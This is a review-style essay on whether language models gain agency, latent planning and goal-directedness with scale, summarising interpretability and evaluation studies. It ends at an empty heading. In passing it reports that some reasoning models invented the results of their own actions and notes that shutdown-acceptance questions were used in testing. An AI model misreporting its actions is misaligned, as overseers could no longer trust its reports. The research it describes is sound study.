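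*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) separates capability from agency. Bengio and colleagues think agency comes in degrees and depends on how intelligent a system is, how goal-directed it is, and what it can do in the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but is almost completely paralysed and so has almost no power to act. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent without being goal-directed. It would look for explanations of what it observes and estimate how likely statements are to be true. They argue that it could predict how agents behave without being an agent itself.

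The Scientist AI is only a proposal, so it is not evidence that a highly capable system can be intelligent without being an agent. Bengio and colleagues also accept two points that support Gwern's view. A model that imitates human writing may take on human goals, including the wish to survive. Anyone could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to reach a goal, following its answer, and telling it the result. The predictor itself would not change, so the agency would come from how someone used it.

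### Greater capability may bring less consistency

The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein questions the assumption that a very intelligent machine would pursue a single goal relentlessly. Acting only in ways that serve one goal is a strict requirement, and a more complex system has more ways to depart from it. People are apparently the cleverest animals, yet their goals conflict and change, and they often sabotage themselves. Sohl-Dickstein found that when language models misbehaved, they were hardly ever pursuing some other clear goal. They usually did something ill-judged that a slightly different prompt might have prevented. Sohl-Dickstein calls this view the hot mess theory of intelligence and supports it with a small survey of other researchers' judgements.

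On this theory, a larger model can achieve more even if it behaves less like an agent with one aim. Sohl-Dickstein treats effectiveness as roughly a system's ability multiplied by the fraction of it the system applies consistently. If ability rises from 100 to 300 while the fraction falls from 0.6 to 0.4, effectiveness doubles from 60 to 120. Sohl-Dickstein also accepts that the trend might reverse if very intelligent systems examined their own behaviour and made it more consistent.

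These views make different predictions, and developers can test them by changing a model's size and its training separately.

| Model | If scale brings agency | If training on outcomes brings agency |
|---|---|---|
| Small, trained only on text | Hardly pursues goals | Pursues no goals |
| Large, trained only on text | Pursues goals | Imitates people who have goals but pursues none |
| Small, also trained on outcomes | Hardly pursues goals | Pursues a narrow goal, perhaps clumsily |
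| Large, also trained on outcomes | Pursues goals | Pursues goals skilfully |

The hot mess theory is compatible with either column, because it predicts that the large models will be less consistent than the small ones wherever their goals come from.

### The argument from brains, step by step

Gwern mentions brains only in passing. Beren, who has compared the brain with AI models in detail, goes further and treats the link between neuron number and intelligence as a natural scaling law, with no reason to stop at the human level. Cantlon and Piantadosi also suggest that whatever sets human thought apart from that of other primates is likely to matter for building AI. None of them sets out a full argument from brain size to agency in AI, but it would go something like this:

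1. Animals with more neurons plan further ahead.
2. They do so because they have more neurons.
3. A larger AI model is like a larger brain in the ways that matter for planning.
4. Whatever plans further ahead is more of an agent.
5. So a large enough AI model will be an agent.

Premise 1, that animals with more neurons plan further ahead, is plausible but untested. Planning may well increase with neuron number, as innovation does in birds, but the jumping spider *Portia* chooses detours despite its tiny brain.

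Premise 2 is that the extra neurons cause the extra planning. The guppy breeding experiment suggests that added brain tissue can improve some abilities, but most comparisons can't separate neuron number from body size, ancestry and diet. Extra neurons may also do little for planning without the right wiring. Gwern accepts a similar condition for AI, since the scaling hypothesis applies only once someone has found a network design that keeps improving as it grows.

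Premise 4, that whatever plans further ahead is more of an agent, is false in general. A faster computer lets a chess program search more moves ahead without making it any more of an agent. The premise looks reasonable for animals because they nearly always plan to get something they want.

### How a larger model differs from a larger brain

Premise 3 treats a larger model as equivalent to a larger brain. The most obvious problem is comparing their sizes. Beren assumes about 1,000 synapses for each neuron outside the cerebellum, counts each synapse as one parameter, and estimates 10 to 30 trillion parameters for a human brain. GPT-3 had around a hundredth of that. If the conversion is roughly right, a model that shows no agency may be too small, so it would be weak evidence against the idea that scale brings agency.

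But the same conversion gives a mouse, with 70 to 100 million neurons, at most about 100 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3 had. Yet mice can find short routes through mazes and pass devaluation tests. If size alone made agents, GPT-3 should have been at least as much of an agent as a mouse. Even Gwern claims only that GPT-3 became an agent when someone gave it a suitable prompt. Beren's figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but on this conversion they count against the view that scale alone makes AI agentic.

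Large models also learn from far more text than people do. Someone who read nonstop for 80 years at 250 words a minute would read about 10 billion words, while large models learn from trillions. Beren thinks brains probably learn more from each piece of data, partly because people and animals can seek out the experiences they need. If so, a model as large as a brain may be less capable than the brain, which weakens the comparison. However, the model's training data also contains far more accounts of people making plans than any person could read.

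Brains look more efficient than they are if we count only what an animal learns in its lifetime, because even a newborn zebra has abilities that evolved over many generations. Zvi reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that this is Karpathy's answer to Sutton. Taking evolution into account makes it less surprising that models need so much text, but it also weakens the case for scale alone, because making a model larger does not give it an equivalent history of selection.

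Animals and language models also learn from different material. Karpathy points out that an animal must handle many tasks at once and can die if it fails at any of them. A language model isn't harmed when it miscounts the letters in a word. Models can therefore be excellent at one thing and poor at another, which makes long tasks harder when one mistake can ruin the rest. But models also learn from what people have written about how to win elections, build bridges and recover from illness, so a model may know how to pursue far more goals than any animal does.

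Sutton goes too far when he says that no basic process of animal learning is anything like imitation. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a study in which some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned from others how to open a puzzle box in one or two stages, though only children managed three. But an ape that copies another presumably wants what is in the box, so its imitation serves a goal it already has, whereas a language model in pretraining imitates people before it has any goal for the imitation to serve.

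Animals also learn throughout their lives. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton objects that a language model's parameters never change during its conversations. An agent has to adjust its methods over time, so this counts against agency in current models. It does so only partly, because a model can still respond to new information in the text it is working on, such as a report that its last attempt failed.

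### No animal in the comparison lacks goals

Even if the first three premises were true, the animal evidence would have a gap. Every brain researchers have compared, from a worm's to an elephant's, belongs to a body with needs and comes from ancestors that survived and reproduced partly because of how they behaved. Hunger changes even a nematode's behaviour, so animals seem to need very few neurons to act on their bodies' needs.

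A simple formula shows why this matters. Let s be the scale of a brain or model, and let n be 1 for anything with needs and a history of selection, and 0 for anything without them. Here are two possible rules for how much agency a system has, where b is the same positive number in both:

agency = b × s

agency = b × s × n

Every animal has an n of 1, so both rules fit the animal data equally well. For a language model with an n of 0, the first rule predicts more agency as the model grows, while the second predicts no agency at any size. Measuring more species would not help researchers choose between the rules, because those species would also have an n of 1. Comparing animals can therefore show what scale adds to an existing agent, but not whether scale creates one.

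The gap may matter in practice, because the part of the brain that sets goals could be quite separate from the part that grows. Beren describes the brain as a group of large networks that learn from experience, surrounded by a thin layer of hard-wired functions. Among other things, this layer sets the brain's objectives according to the state of the body. It has few parameters but a great deal of influence. If Beren is right, enlarging the learning networks would make an animal better at getting food, but its desire for food would still come from the hard-wired layer. This is a rough sketch of the brain, but it shows how a very large network could lack goals of its own.

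Selection may also explain why intelligent animals behave consistently. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution keeps an increase in intelligence only if the animal uses it to survive and reproduce. An intelligent animal that was too erratic to feed itself reliably would leave few descendants. Developers may keep an intelligent but erratic model because it is still useful, so consistency in intelligent animals gives little reason to expect it in models.

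### Goals borrowed from text

Gwern has a good answer to this. A language model has no needs, but the people who wrote its training text did, and much of what they wrote is about getting what they wanted. A model might learn these patterns without having any needs itself. In the formula, imitating people would give it some of the benefit of an n of 1.

The devaluation test shows how this could work. Suppose a model is continuing a story about a girl who presses a lever for grapes and then eats so many that she feels sick. A model that predicts well will write that she stops pressing. Her behavior in the story depends on what the lever brings and whether she wants it now, which are the two requirements for goal-directed action. If the model's text controlled a real lever, the pressing would stop there too, and the model would pass the test without ever having been hungry.

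A text predictor may write a boy who loves grapes in one story and a character with different goals in the next. These goals belong to the characters and change with the prompt, whereas an agent's goals have to last. To get lasting goals from a text predictor, someone has to keep it to one character through the prompt or further training. A larger model might portray each character more convincingly without being more likely to stick to one.

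Gwern's answer also changes the claim, because if goals come from human text, scale alone is not enough and the comparison with animal brains adds little to the argument. Gwern tries to avoid relying on human text by arguing that a model might develop agency even from data about nature. People can predict a river's course by treating it as if it were trying to get downhill, without calculating every current. A network that had to predict many different systems might learn a general version of this shortcut, identifying what each system seems to be minimising and working out how it would do so.

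Gwern admits that a network would probably not learn this from a single problem, such as predicting the orbit of Pluto, because a simpler method would do. Nobody knows how varied the problems would need to be. A network that did learn the shortcut would have a method for working out how to reach a goal, which is useful for planning, but it could use that method to predict rivers and planets without pursuing any goal itself.

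## How planning inside language models changes with their size

Developers often release a language model in several sizes that share a general design. Researchers can therefore compare a version with 0.6 billion parameters with one that has 14 billion, without the differences in ancestry, body and diet that complicate comparisons of cats and bears. The developer may have trained the sizes somewhat differently, but comparing them still isolates the effect of scale better than any comparison of species does. Researchers can also read a model's internal state at any moment, alter it and see what the model does next.

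### Why predicting a later word is not enough

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on these activations, and it can often predict a word that the model will write several tokens later. Some researchers have taken this as evidence of planning.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) argues that a model isn't necessarily planning just because a probe can predict its later output from its internal activations. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could easily predict the later 12, even though the model only has to add two each time. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses, much as a rat's place cells may trace a path without affecting the rat's choice.

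Researchers can test whether a language model relies on a plan by changing its internal activations. Hanna and Ameisen gave several models the first sentence of a short story and asked them to introduce an animal in the second. In some of the models, before any text had been written, a probe could often predict which of four common animals would appear. The researchers then replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had relied on a plan stored there, it should have switched to that animal. It did so less than 10% of the time, and usually kept the original one. The sentences also gave the model little to prepare for, since "a small, curious" could introduce a rabbit as easily as a fox.

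Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning. The first, forward planning, is that the model has an internal representation of a later word or concept, and this representation causes it to produce that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier text that prepares for the word.

The second condition rules out many cases where a model represents a word before writing it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would have written "is" whatever the capital was, so it didn't choose "is" to prepare for "Austin".

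### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

English has a convenient test of backward planning, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word that comes afterwards. Hanna and Ameisen gave models in the Qwen-3 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To see how a model reached its answer, they used transcoders. These are extra networks that learn to imitate parts of the model with a large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. Each unit, called a feature, tends to respond to one concept, and researchers can trace how features activate one another. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the process went roughly like this:

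1. At the word "is", features for accounting become active, although "accountant" cannot come next.
2. These activate features that promote words beginning with "acc".
3. Those in turn activate features that promote "an".
4. The model writes "an", and then "accountant".

The accounting features help to cause both the noun and the article before it, so they meet both conditions.

The researchers used 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, of which 353 called for "a". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the informative scores are those for "an". A second task tested verbs. After reading that there were two cats and one went away, the model had to continue "Now, there" with "is" rather than "are".

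| Parameters | Wrote "an" when needed | Wrote "is" when needed | Planning features active when "an" was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Rarely or never | Few |
| 4 billion | Sometimes | Slightly less than half the time | Many when right, far fewer when wrong |
| 8 billion | Sometimes | Always | Many when right, far fewer when wrong |
| 14 billion | Over 80% of the time | Always | Many in both cases |

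When the small models had to produce the verb themselves, they wrote things like "there are 1 dog". They could still subtract, because every model gave the right number when the researchers supplied the correct verb.

Removing the planning features made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right. Multiplying their activity by five made "an" much more likely in cases it had got wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Amplifying randomly chosen features did not help. Removing or amplifying the planning features had little effect when the right article was "a", probably because models write "a" by default.

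Most of the accounting features' effect on "an" must pass through intermediate features, rather than coming directly from how often the two occur together. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the accounting features while holding all the others fixed, most of the effect disappeared. A model could also produce "an accountant" without planning by treating it as a single unit, though this is less plausible for "is 1 dog".

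These models had further training in following instructions. Versions with only pretraining were slightly better at choosing "an" but never became reliable at choosing "is". Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the training material explains this, since choosing "is" involves arithmetic, and later training concentrates on arithmetic. If so, learning to predict text can be enough to produce this small amount of planning, as Gwern's view would suggest.

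The ability to plan does not carry over evenly to other languages. In Spanish, where the models had to choose "el" or "la" before a noun, no model of any size wrote "la" more than 60% of the time when it was correct, and few planning features were active. Chinese puts a measure word before many nouns, a little like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When the researchers swapped planning features between ten Chinese sentences, the measure word changed to match about 20% of the time in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. Models seem to learn to plan one task at a time, starting with those that come up often in training.

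### A rhyme at the end of the line

Choosing an article requires looking only a word or two ahead. The idea for a longer test, and for the two conditions, came from a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model already represented "rabbit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as the end. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that this evidence came from a few examples in one model, which outsiders cannot examine.

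Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of rhyme planning in Qwen-3, using 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it seemed to begin most second lines without planning the rhyme. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line ending caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

The researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and added those for another. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from second lines written with and without this change. If the model had been preparing for the new rhyme, the altered line should have made it more likely to produce that rhyme, but it did so about equally often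 after either line.

The models showed a few signs of shorter plans. In some couplets that ended "in the night", a feature for "night" was active before the model reached the word. When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features while a model was continuing a simple story, it sometimes wrote a whole suitable phrase, such as "a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, but even at best, only about 10% of the outputs contained the feature's word, made sense and prepared for the word.

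### Information that grows with size but goes unused

Qwen3 models might simply plan poorly. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 (Google) and Llama-3 (Meta) families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes did much better than probes at the start of the second line. The gap rose from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma model to 0.38 in the largest, but it was too small to distinguish from zero in Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters.

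This evidence alone suggests that planning grows with size in all three families. Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used the information. They took two prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from the second prompt into the first. If the next line rhymed with "fear", the copied activations must have influenced the rhyme. The table gives the share of lines that switched rhyme when they copied activations in every layer.

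| Model | Parameters | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 1% | 7% |
| | 8 billion | 53% | 2% |
| | 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 | 1 billion | 37% | 1% |
| | 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| | 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 | 1 billion | 59% | 2% |
| | 8 billion | 79% | 0% |
| | 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

The figures for the last word are weak evidence of planning. Replacing a word's activations in every layer is almost the same as giving the model a different word, so even a model that looked back for the rhyme only when it had to produce one would switch rhymes. The line break provides stronger evidence, because a model that uses a rhyme stored there has collected it before starting the new line. Only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model used a rhyme stored at the line break. About halfway through its layers, the information that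 controlled the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, which are components that copy information from one position in a text to another.

Each percentage comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 attempts at each, so different prompts could easily change the exact figures. But the contrast at the line break is too large to be sampling noise, and it reappeared when Ma and Rui used another method on the largest model of each family. Size does not explain the contrast, since a Llama model with well over twice as many parameters showed almost no effect, and Maar and colleagues found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma2 9B, an older model with a third as many. Something about how certain Gemma models were designed or trained must matter, but nobody has identified it.

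### Why another team found planning in every model

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including versions with and without instruction tuning. They call latent planning universal and report that even their smallest models do it, though less strongly. Most of the apparent conflict with the other results comes from differences in what each team measured.

They used a method called steering. To change a rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain", they averaged a model's activations over many lines with each ending, took the difference between the two averages, and added 1.5 times that difference at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in the Gemma models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. These results agree with Ma and Rui's on where a model stores the rhyme.

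Maar's team disagrees with Hanna and Ameisen about whether the rest of the line prepares for the rhyme. The team took second lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the last word and the whole of the first line, and asked the model to supply the missing word. Any clue that the word should rhyme with "brick" then had to come from the remaining words. Every model produced the right rhyme more often than chance. Lines written after steering towards a new rhyme also gave clues to that rhyme about as well as ordinary lines did to the original.

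Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and, in their main comparison, kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word. This could have hidden a small contribution from the rest of the line. They also studied only Qwen models, and their method misses many rhyme features.

The two sets of results are consistent if most of the preparation happens in the last few words of the line. A model that writes "the day and" has made "night" very likely, even if it began the line without a planned ending. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the planned rhyme forward, and these usually affected word choice only towards the end of the line. Such late preparation would count as backward planning under their missing-word test, but the plan would be much shorter than the one in the rabbit couplet, where the model changed the structure of the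 line to reach a different ending.

Different standards also explain why the two teams' results on "a" and "an" differed. Maar's team asked questions with answers such as "an elephant" or "a whale", and steered the model from one answer towards the other. In all 23 models, this shifted the share of answers with "a" or "an" in the expected direction, which can happen even when a model still often chooses the wrong article. Maar's team also included an example of each article in the prompts, and used the position and layer where steering worked best. Hanna and Ameisen's test required the model to choose "an" by itself, so a model with a weak tendency to plan ahead would pass Maar's test and fail theirs. Hanna and Ameisen also found some planning features in models that did badly, so both teams' evidence suggests that some planning appears in small models and becomes reliable in larger ones.

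### How many steps a model can plan without writing them down

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a puzzle to test how many steps ahead a model can work something out, which rhymes do not show. The model gets a list of links that form a star, with several branches of equal length running out from a centre. It also gets a target point, always at the end of a branch, and has to name the first point on the path from the centre to that target.

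Suppose a star has centre A and two branches, A–B–C–D and A–E–F–G. If the target is D, the model has to trace back from D to C to B, then answer B. Nothing near the centre distinguishes B from E, so a model that can't trace the links has to guess. Xu and colleagues count this puzzle as three steps, one for each link in the branch. The model must answer immediately, without writing anything down. This is closer to what psychologists call planning than choosing "an" is, because the answer depends on following a chain of links to its end.

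The researchers trained each model on puzzles of a single length and rewarded only the final answer. They counted a length as learned if a model did clearly better than guessing for at least one number of branches. They could not train GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, so they showed it some solved examples instead, with its written reasoning switched off.

| Model | Parameters | Most steps |
|---|---|---|
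| Small network with no earlier training | 1.6 million | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Not published | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with solved examples | Not published | 7 |

Qwen3-32B has 20,000 times as many parameters as the small network and had also learned from an enormous amount of text, but it could plan only two steps further. Size helped much more with handling additional branches. The small network could not solve three-step puzzles with ten branches, while Qwen 2.5-7B solved them perfectly. None of the trained models could learn a six-step puzzle with two branches, even though it has only 13 points.

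The models seem to be limited mainly by their difficulty in discovering the method. Those trained on puzzles of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but some trained on shorter puzzles could then solve eight-step ones. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which even small networks learned to look at least 15 steps ahead when their training mixed easy puzzles with hard ones. A network that already has a method can extend it by repeating it once more. A network that sees only long puzzles isn't rewarded for getting halfway, because its answers don't improve until it gets every step right.

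When Xu and colleagues taught a model to write out each step, it solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 rounds of adjustment to its parameters. A language model passes information through its layers once for each token, so an unwritten plan has to fit within that single pass. If the model writes down a step, it can read the result and use the same circuits for the next one. This has an effect like the loops that Barron and colleagues consider important in brains. Current AI systems mostly write out their plans on long tasks, so a limit of seven or eight unwritten steps is a poor measure of how far ahead they can plan in practice.

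The puzzles are also artificial, since real problems usually contain clues that let a planner discard bad options early. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more training data might raise the limit somewhat.

### Why pretraining may give little reason to plan

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways of predicting text, which would explain why small models plan so little. Pretraining also shields a model from the results of planning badly. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", the training program adjusts its parameters slightly and then supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue a sentence from its own wrong word.

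In reinforcement learning, a model continues from whatever it has written, so an early mistake can spoil the result. Hanna and Ameisen therefore expect such training to put more pressure on a model to plan. Their argument gives some support to the view that agency comes from training on outcomes, although it concerns planning and not goals. The evidence so far is indirect. In Maar's study, instruction-tuned models scored higher on planning than versions without that tuning, but instruction tuning can include imitation of good answers as well as rewards. A direct test would train one copy of a pretrained model on more text and another with rewards for finished couplets, then check whether each stores a rhyme at the line break.

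### Larger models and longer aims

All the models that these teams studied have fewer parameters than GPT-3 had in 2020, and today's leading models are far more capable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of the model to describe the original's activations in words and another to turn the description back into activations. At the line break in the carrot couplet, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the edited description back into activations, and steered the model toward them.

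The steering worked about half the time, and the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other lines were odd, perhaps because the edit did not give the model a complete alternative plan. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to plan a rhyme before it starts the line, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. One couplet cannot show whether it plans further ahead or more often than smaller models.

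*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, 2026) reports that how far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. It found that models keep information about correct continuations they don't go on to use. A planner that compares several options would need this information, but its presence doesn't show that the model compares anything, for the same reason that a probe can't show that a model plans.

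Even the clearest cases of latent planning may involve less than animal planning does. A model that represents "accountant" and then writes "an" need not have evaluated the result of writing "a". It may have learned that "an" goes with "accountant", much as a crow that sees a platform might be reminded of a stone. The star puzzles are harder to explain by learned association, because each star is new and the model has to follow that star's links.

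Planning a word is also different from maintaining a lasting goal. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night". In couplets with that rhyme, the feature tends to be active at the end of the first line and on the following line break, where the model can use it to prepare the second line. It is inactive on the next line break, after the rhyme is complete. To pursue a goal through a long task, a model would have to keep the goal active, or keep restoring it, across many sentences.

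## Whether larger models pursue goals more fully and more consistently

A model can keep a goal active through a long task and still pursue it poorly. It may make less effort than it could, for example by guessing a length it could measure. Or it may pursue different goals from one attempt to the next. Researchers measure these two problems differently, and a model could easily have one without the other.

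### Abilities left unused

A poor result doesn't show that a model made little effort, because it may have lacked the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

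A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than acting at random scores 0.

The tasks involved simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one, the model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%, so a careful model would take several and average them. In another, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors there to simulate how tall a tower it would build if it always measured that carefully.

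With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the best two make one of 17.5. Suppose a model can measure well enough to reach 17.4 centimetres but reaches only 16.8. Its goal-directedness is the height it gained over the random average divided by the height it could have gained, which is 1.8/2.4, or 0.75. A model that measures badly and could reach only 16.2 centimetres scores 1 if it reaches 16.2, even though its tower is shorter.

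In another task, the model had to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, it also had to build the towers, and each move had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one. There was also a 20% chance that a Wikipedia passage would appear as a distraction. The last task combined measuring, working out the arrangement and building.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that required measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but took only one. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o got lower goal-directedness scores because they could build a requested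 arrangement almost perfectly but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out the arrangement.

Longer text did not explain the lost performance. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of what it could do. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Except for the Gemini models, the ranking was also similar in a test where a tower collapsed and the model could either rebuild it or give up.

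The study can't show how goal-directedness changes with size, because the developers have not published the models' sizes. Gemini 2.0 Flash belongs to Google's lighter and cheaper line, so its high score suggests that a model doesn't have to be the largest available to use its abilities well. But it was also newer than most of the others. The study excluded some models that reason at length before answering because, when tested, they often invented the results of their own actions.

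### A key that opens nothing

A model can also miss its goal because it represents its surroundings incorrectly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the behaviour and internal activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, as it navigated mazes drawn in text. The model chose worse moves in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Rotating a maze, mirroring it or swapping the start and the goal made no detectable difference, so the model was probably not relying on fixed responses to particular layouts.

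When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. After the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. This looks a little like habit. As in a contingency degradation test, a useful action had become pointless, and the model mostly but not fully adjusted.

Probes recovered a rough map of the maze from the model's activations, including the positions of the model and the goal. Before the model began its written reasoning, probes also recovered plans several moves long. After the reasoning, the activations were more informative about the next move. The model's moves broadly fitted its map. A move that is wrong in the real maze may be right on that map, in which case the model is pursuing its goal with bad information.

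As with rhymes, a probe can recover information that a model doesn't use, and a study of one model can't show the effect of size. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would help. If larger models had better maps but wasted just as many moves, judged by those maps, size would have improved their knowledge of the maze but not their pursuit of the goal.

### How much depends on the description of the goal

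Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. All three goals predict the same run, so an observer could tell them apart only by changing the maze or the food. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a formal description fits a system, and that a different description could give a different score. They accept that Everitt's method could, in theory, avoid some of the problems they find in other measures, because it accounts for what an agent can do.

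In the block-tower task, how well a model does can depend heavily on how its goal is described. Suppose the goal is a tall tower built with little effort, and each measurement counts as a loss of 0.1 centimetres. A model that measures five blocks once each and builds a tower of 16.8 centimetres ends up with 16.3. A model that measures each block five times and reaches 17.4 ends up with 14.9. The first model, which scored 0.75 before, now does better than the second. A model could realistically have such a goal because developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

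The objection is strong against treating a single score as the amount of goal-directedness inside a model, but weaker against comparing models. If two models have the same instructions and skill, and one builds taller towers, the difference matters to users who want tall towers. Researchers face the same difficulty with people, as the devaluation tests with snacks showed.

### Rating animals and machines for coherence

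An agent that uses all its abilities towards a goal on one occasion may not pursue the same goal on the next. Sohl-Dickstein measured this consistency, or coherence, in the 2023 survey behind the hot mess theory. One person listed AI models, another non-human organisms, a third well-known people and a fourth institutions, for 60 entries in all. Five raters then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well their behaviour fitted a single, consistent set of goals. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters the hypothesis.

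On average, the raters judged more intelligent entries less coherent, and this held within each group (living creatures, institutions and AI models). They also judged AI models far less coherent than living creatures judged equally intelligent.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood "coherence" differently. They may also have mistaken complicated goals for inconsistent ones. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and only seem less so because people understand fewer of their actions. All the raters had scientific training and knew Sohl-Dickstein personally. The survey is therefore better evidence of how a few researchers see animals and machines than of how animals and machines behave.

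Sohl-Dickstein suggests measuring coherence in animals more objectively, by the share of a scarce resource, such as time or food, that an animal spends on activities not directly linked to survival and reproduction. Researchers would have to decide whether play counts as directly linked. If it doesn't, a young ape that plays often would seem less coherent than a lizard sitting on a rock, even if the play later makes the ape better at finding food.

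### Repeating the same mistake or making a new one

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced raters' opinions with measurements. The team, which includes Sohl-Dickstein, gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy has only bias. One that is right on average but gives a different reading each time has only variance. The researchers then calculated

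error incoherence = variance / error.

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, as it might if it were steadily pursuing the wrong goal. A score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would accept being shut down. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, which is hard to reconcile with a stable goal of continuing to run.

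The clearest result was that, across all these tasks, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was not only because harder questions take longer. Among attempts at the same science question or software repair, the longer half were about as successful as the shorter half, but their errors were much less consistent. Averaging several attempts made the errors more consistent, but this is often impossible for a model acting in the world, because it can't undo its first attempt and start again.

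The effect of model size was mixed.

| Models and task | Error incoherence in larger models |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, easy questions | Lower |
| Qwen3, hardest questions | About the same or higher, with noisy results |
| Gemma 3, four of five groups of questions | Lower |
| Gemma 3, hardest group | Slightly higher |
| Llama 3, hardest general-knowledge questions | No rise |
| Small networks trained to imitate an optimiser | Higher |

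The networks in the last row, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that a network learns the right objective before it learns to pursue that objective reliably.

### How a better model can seem less coherent

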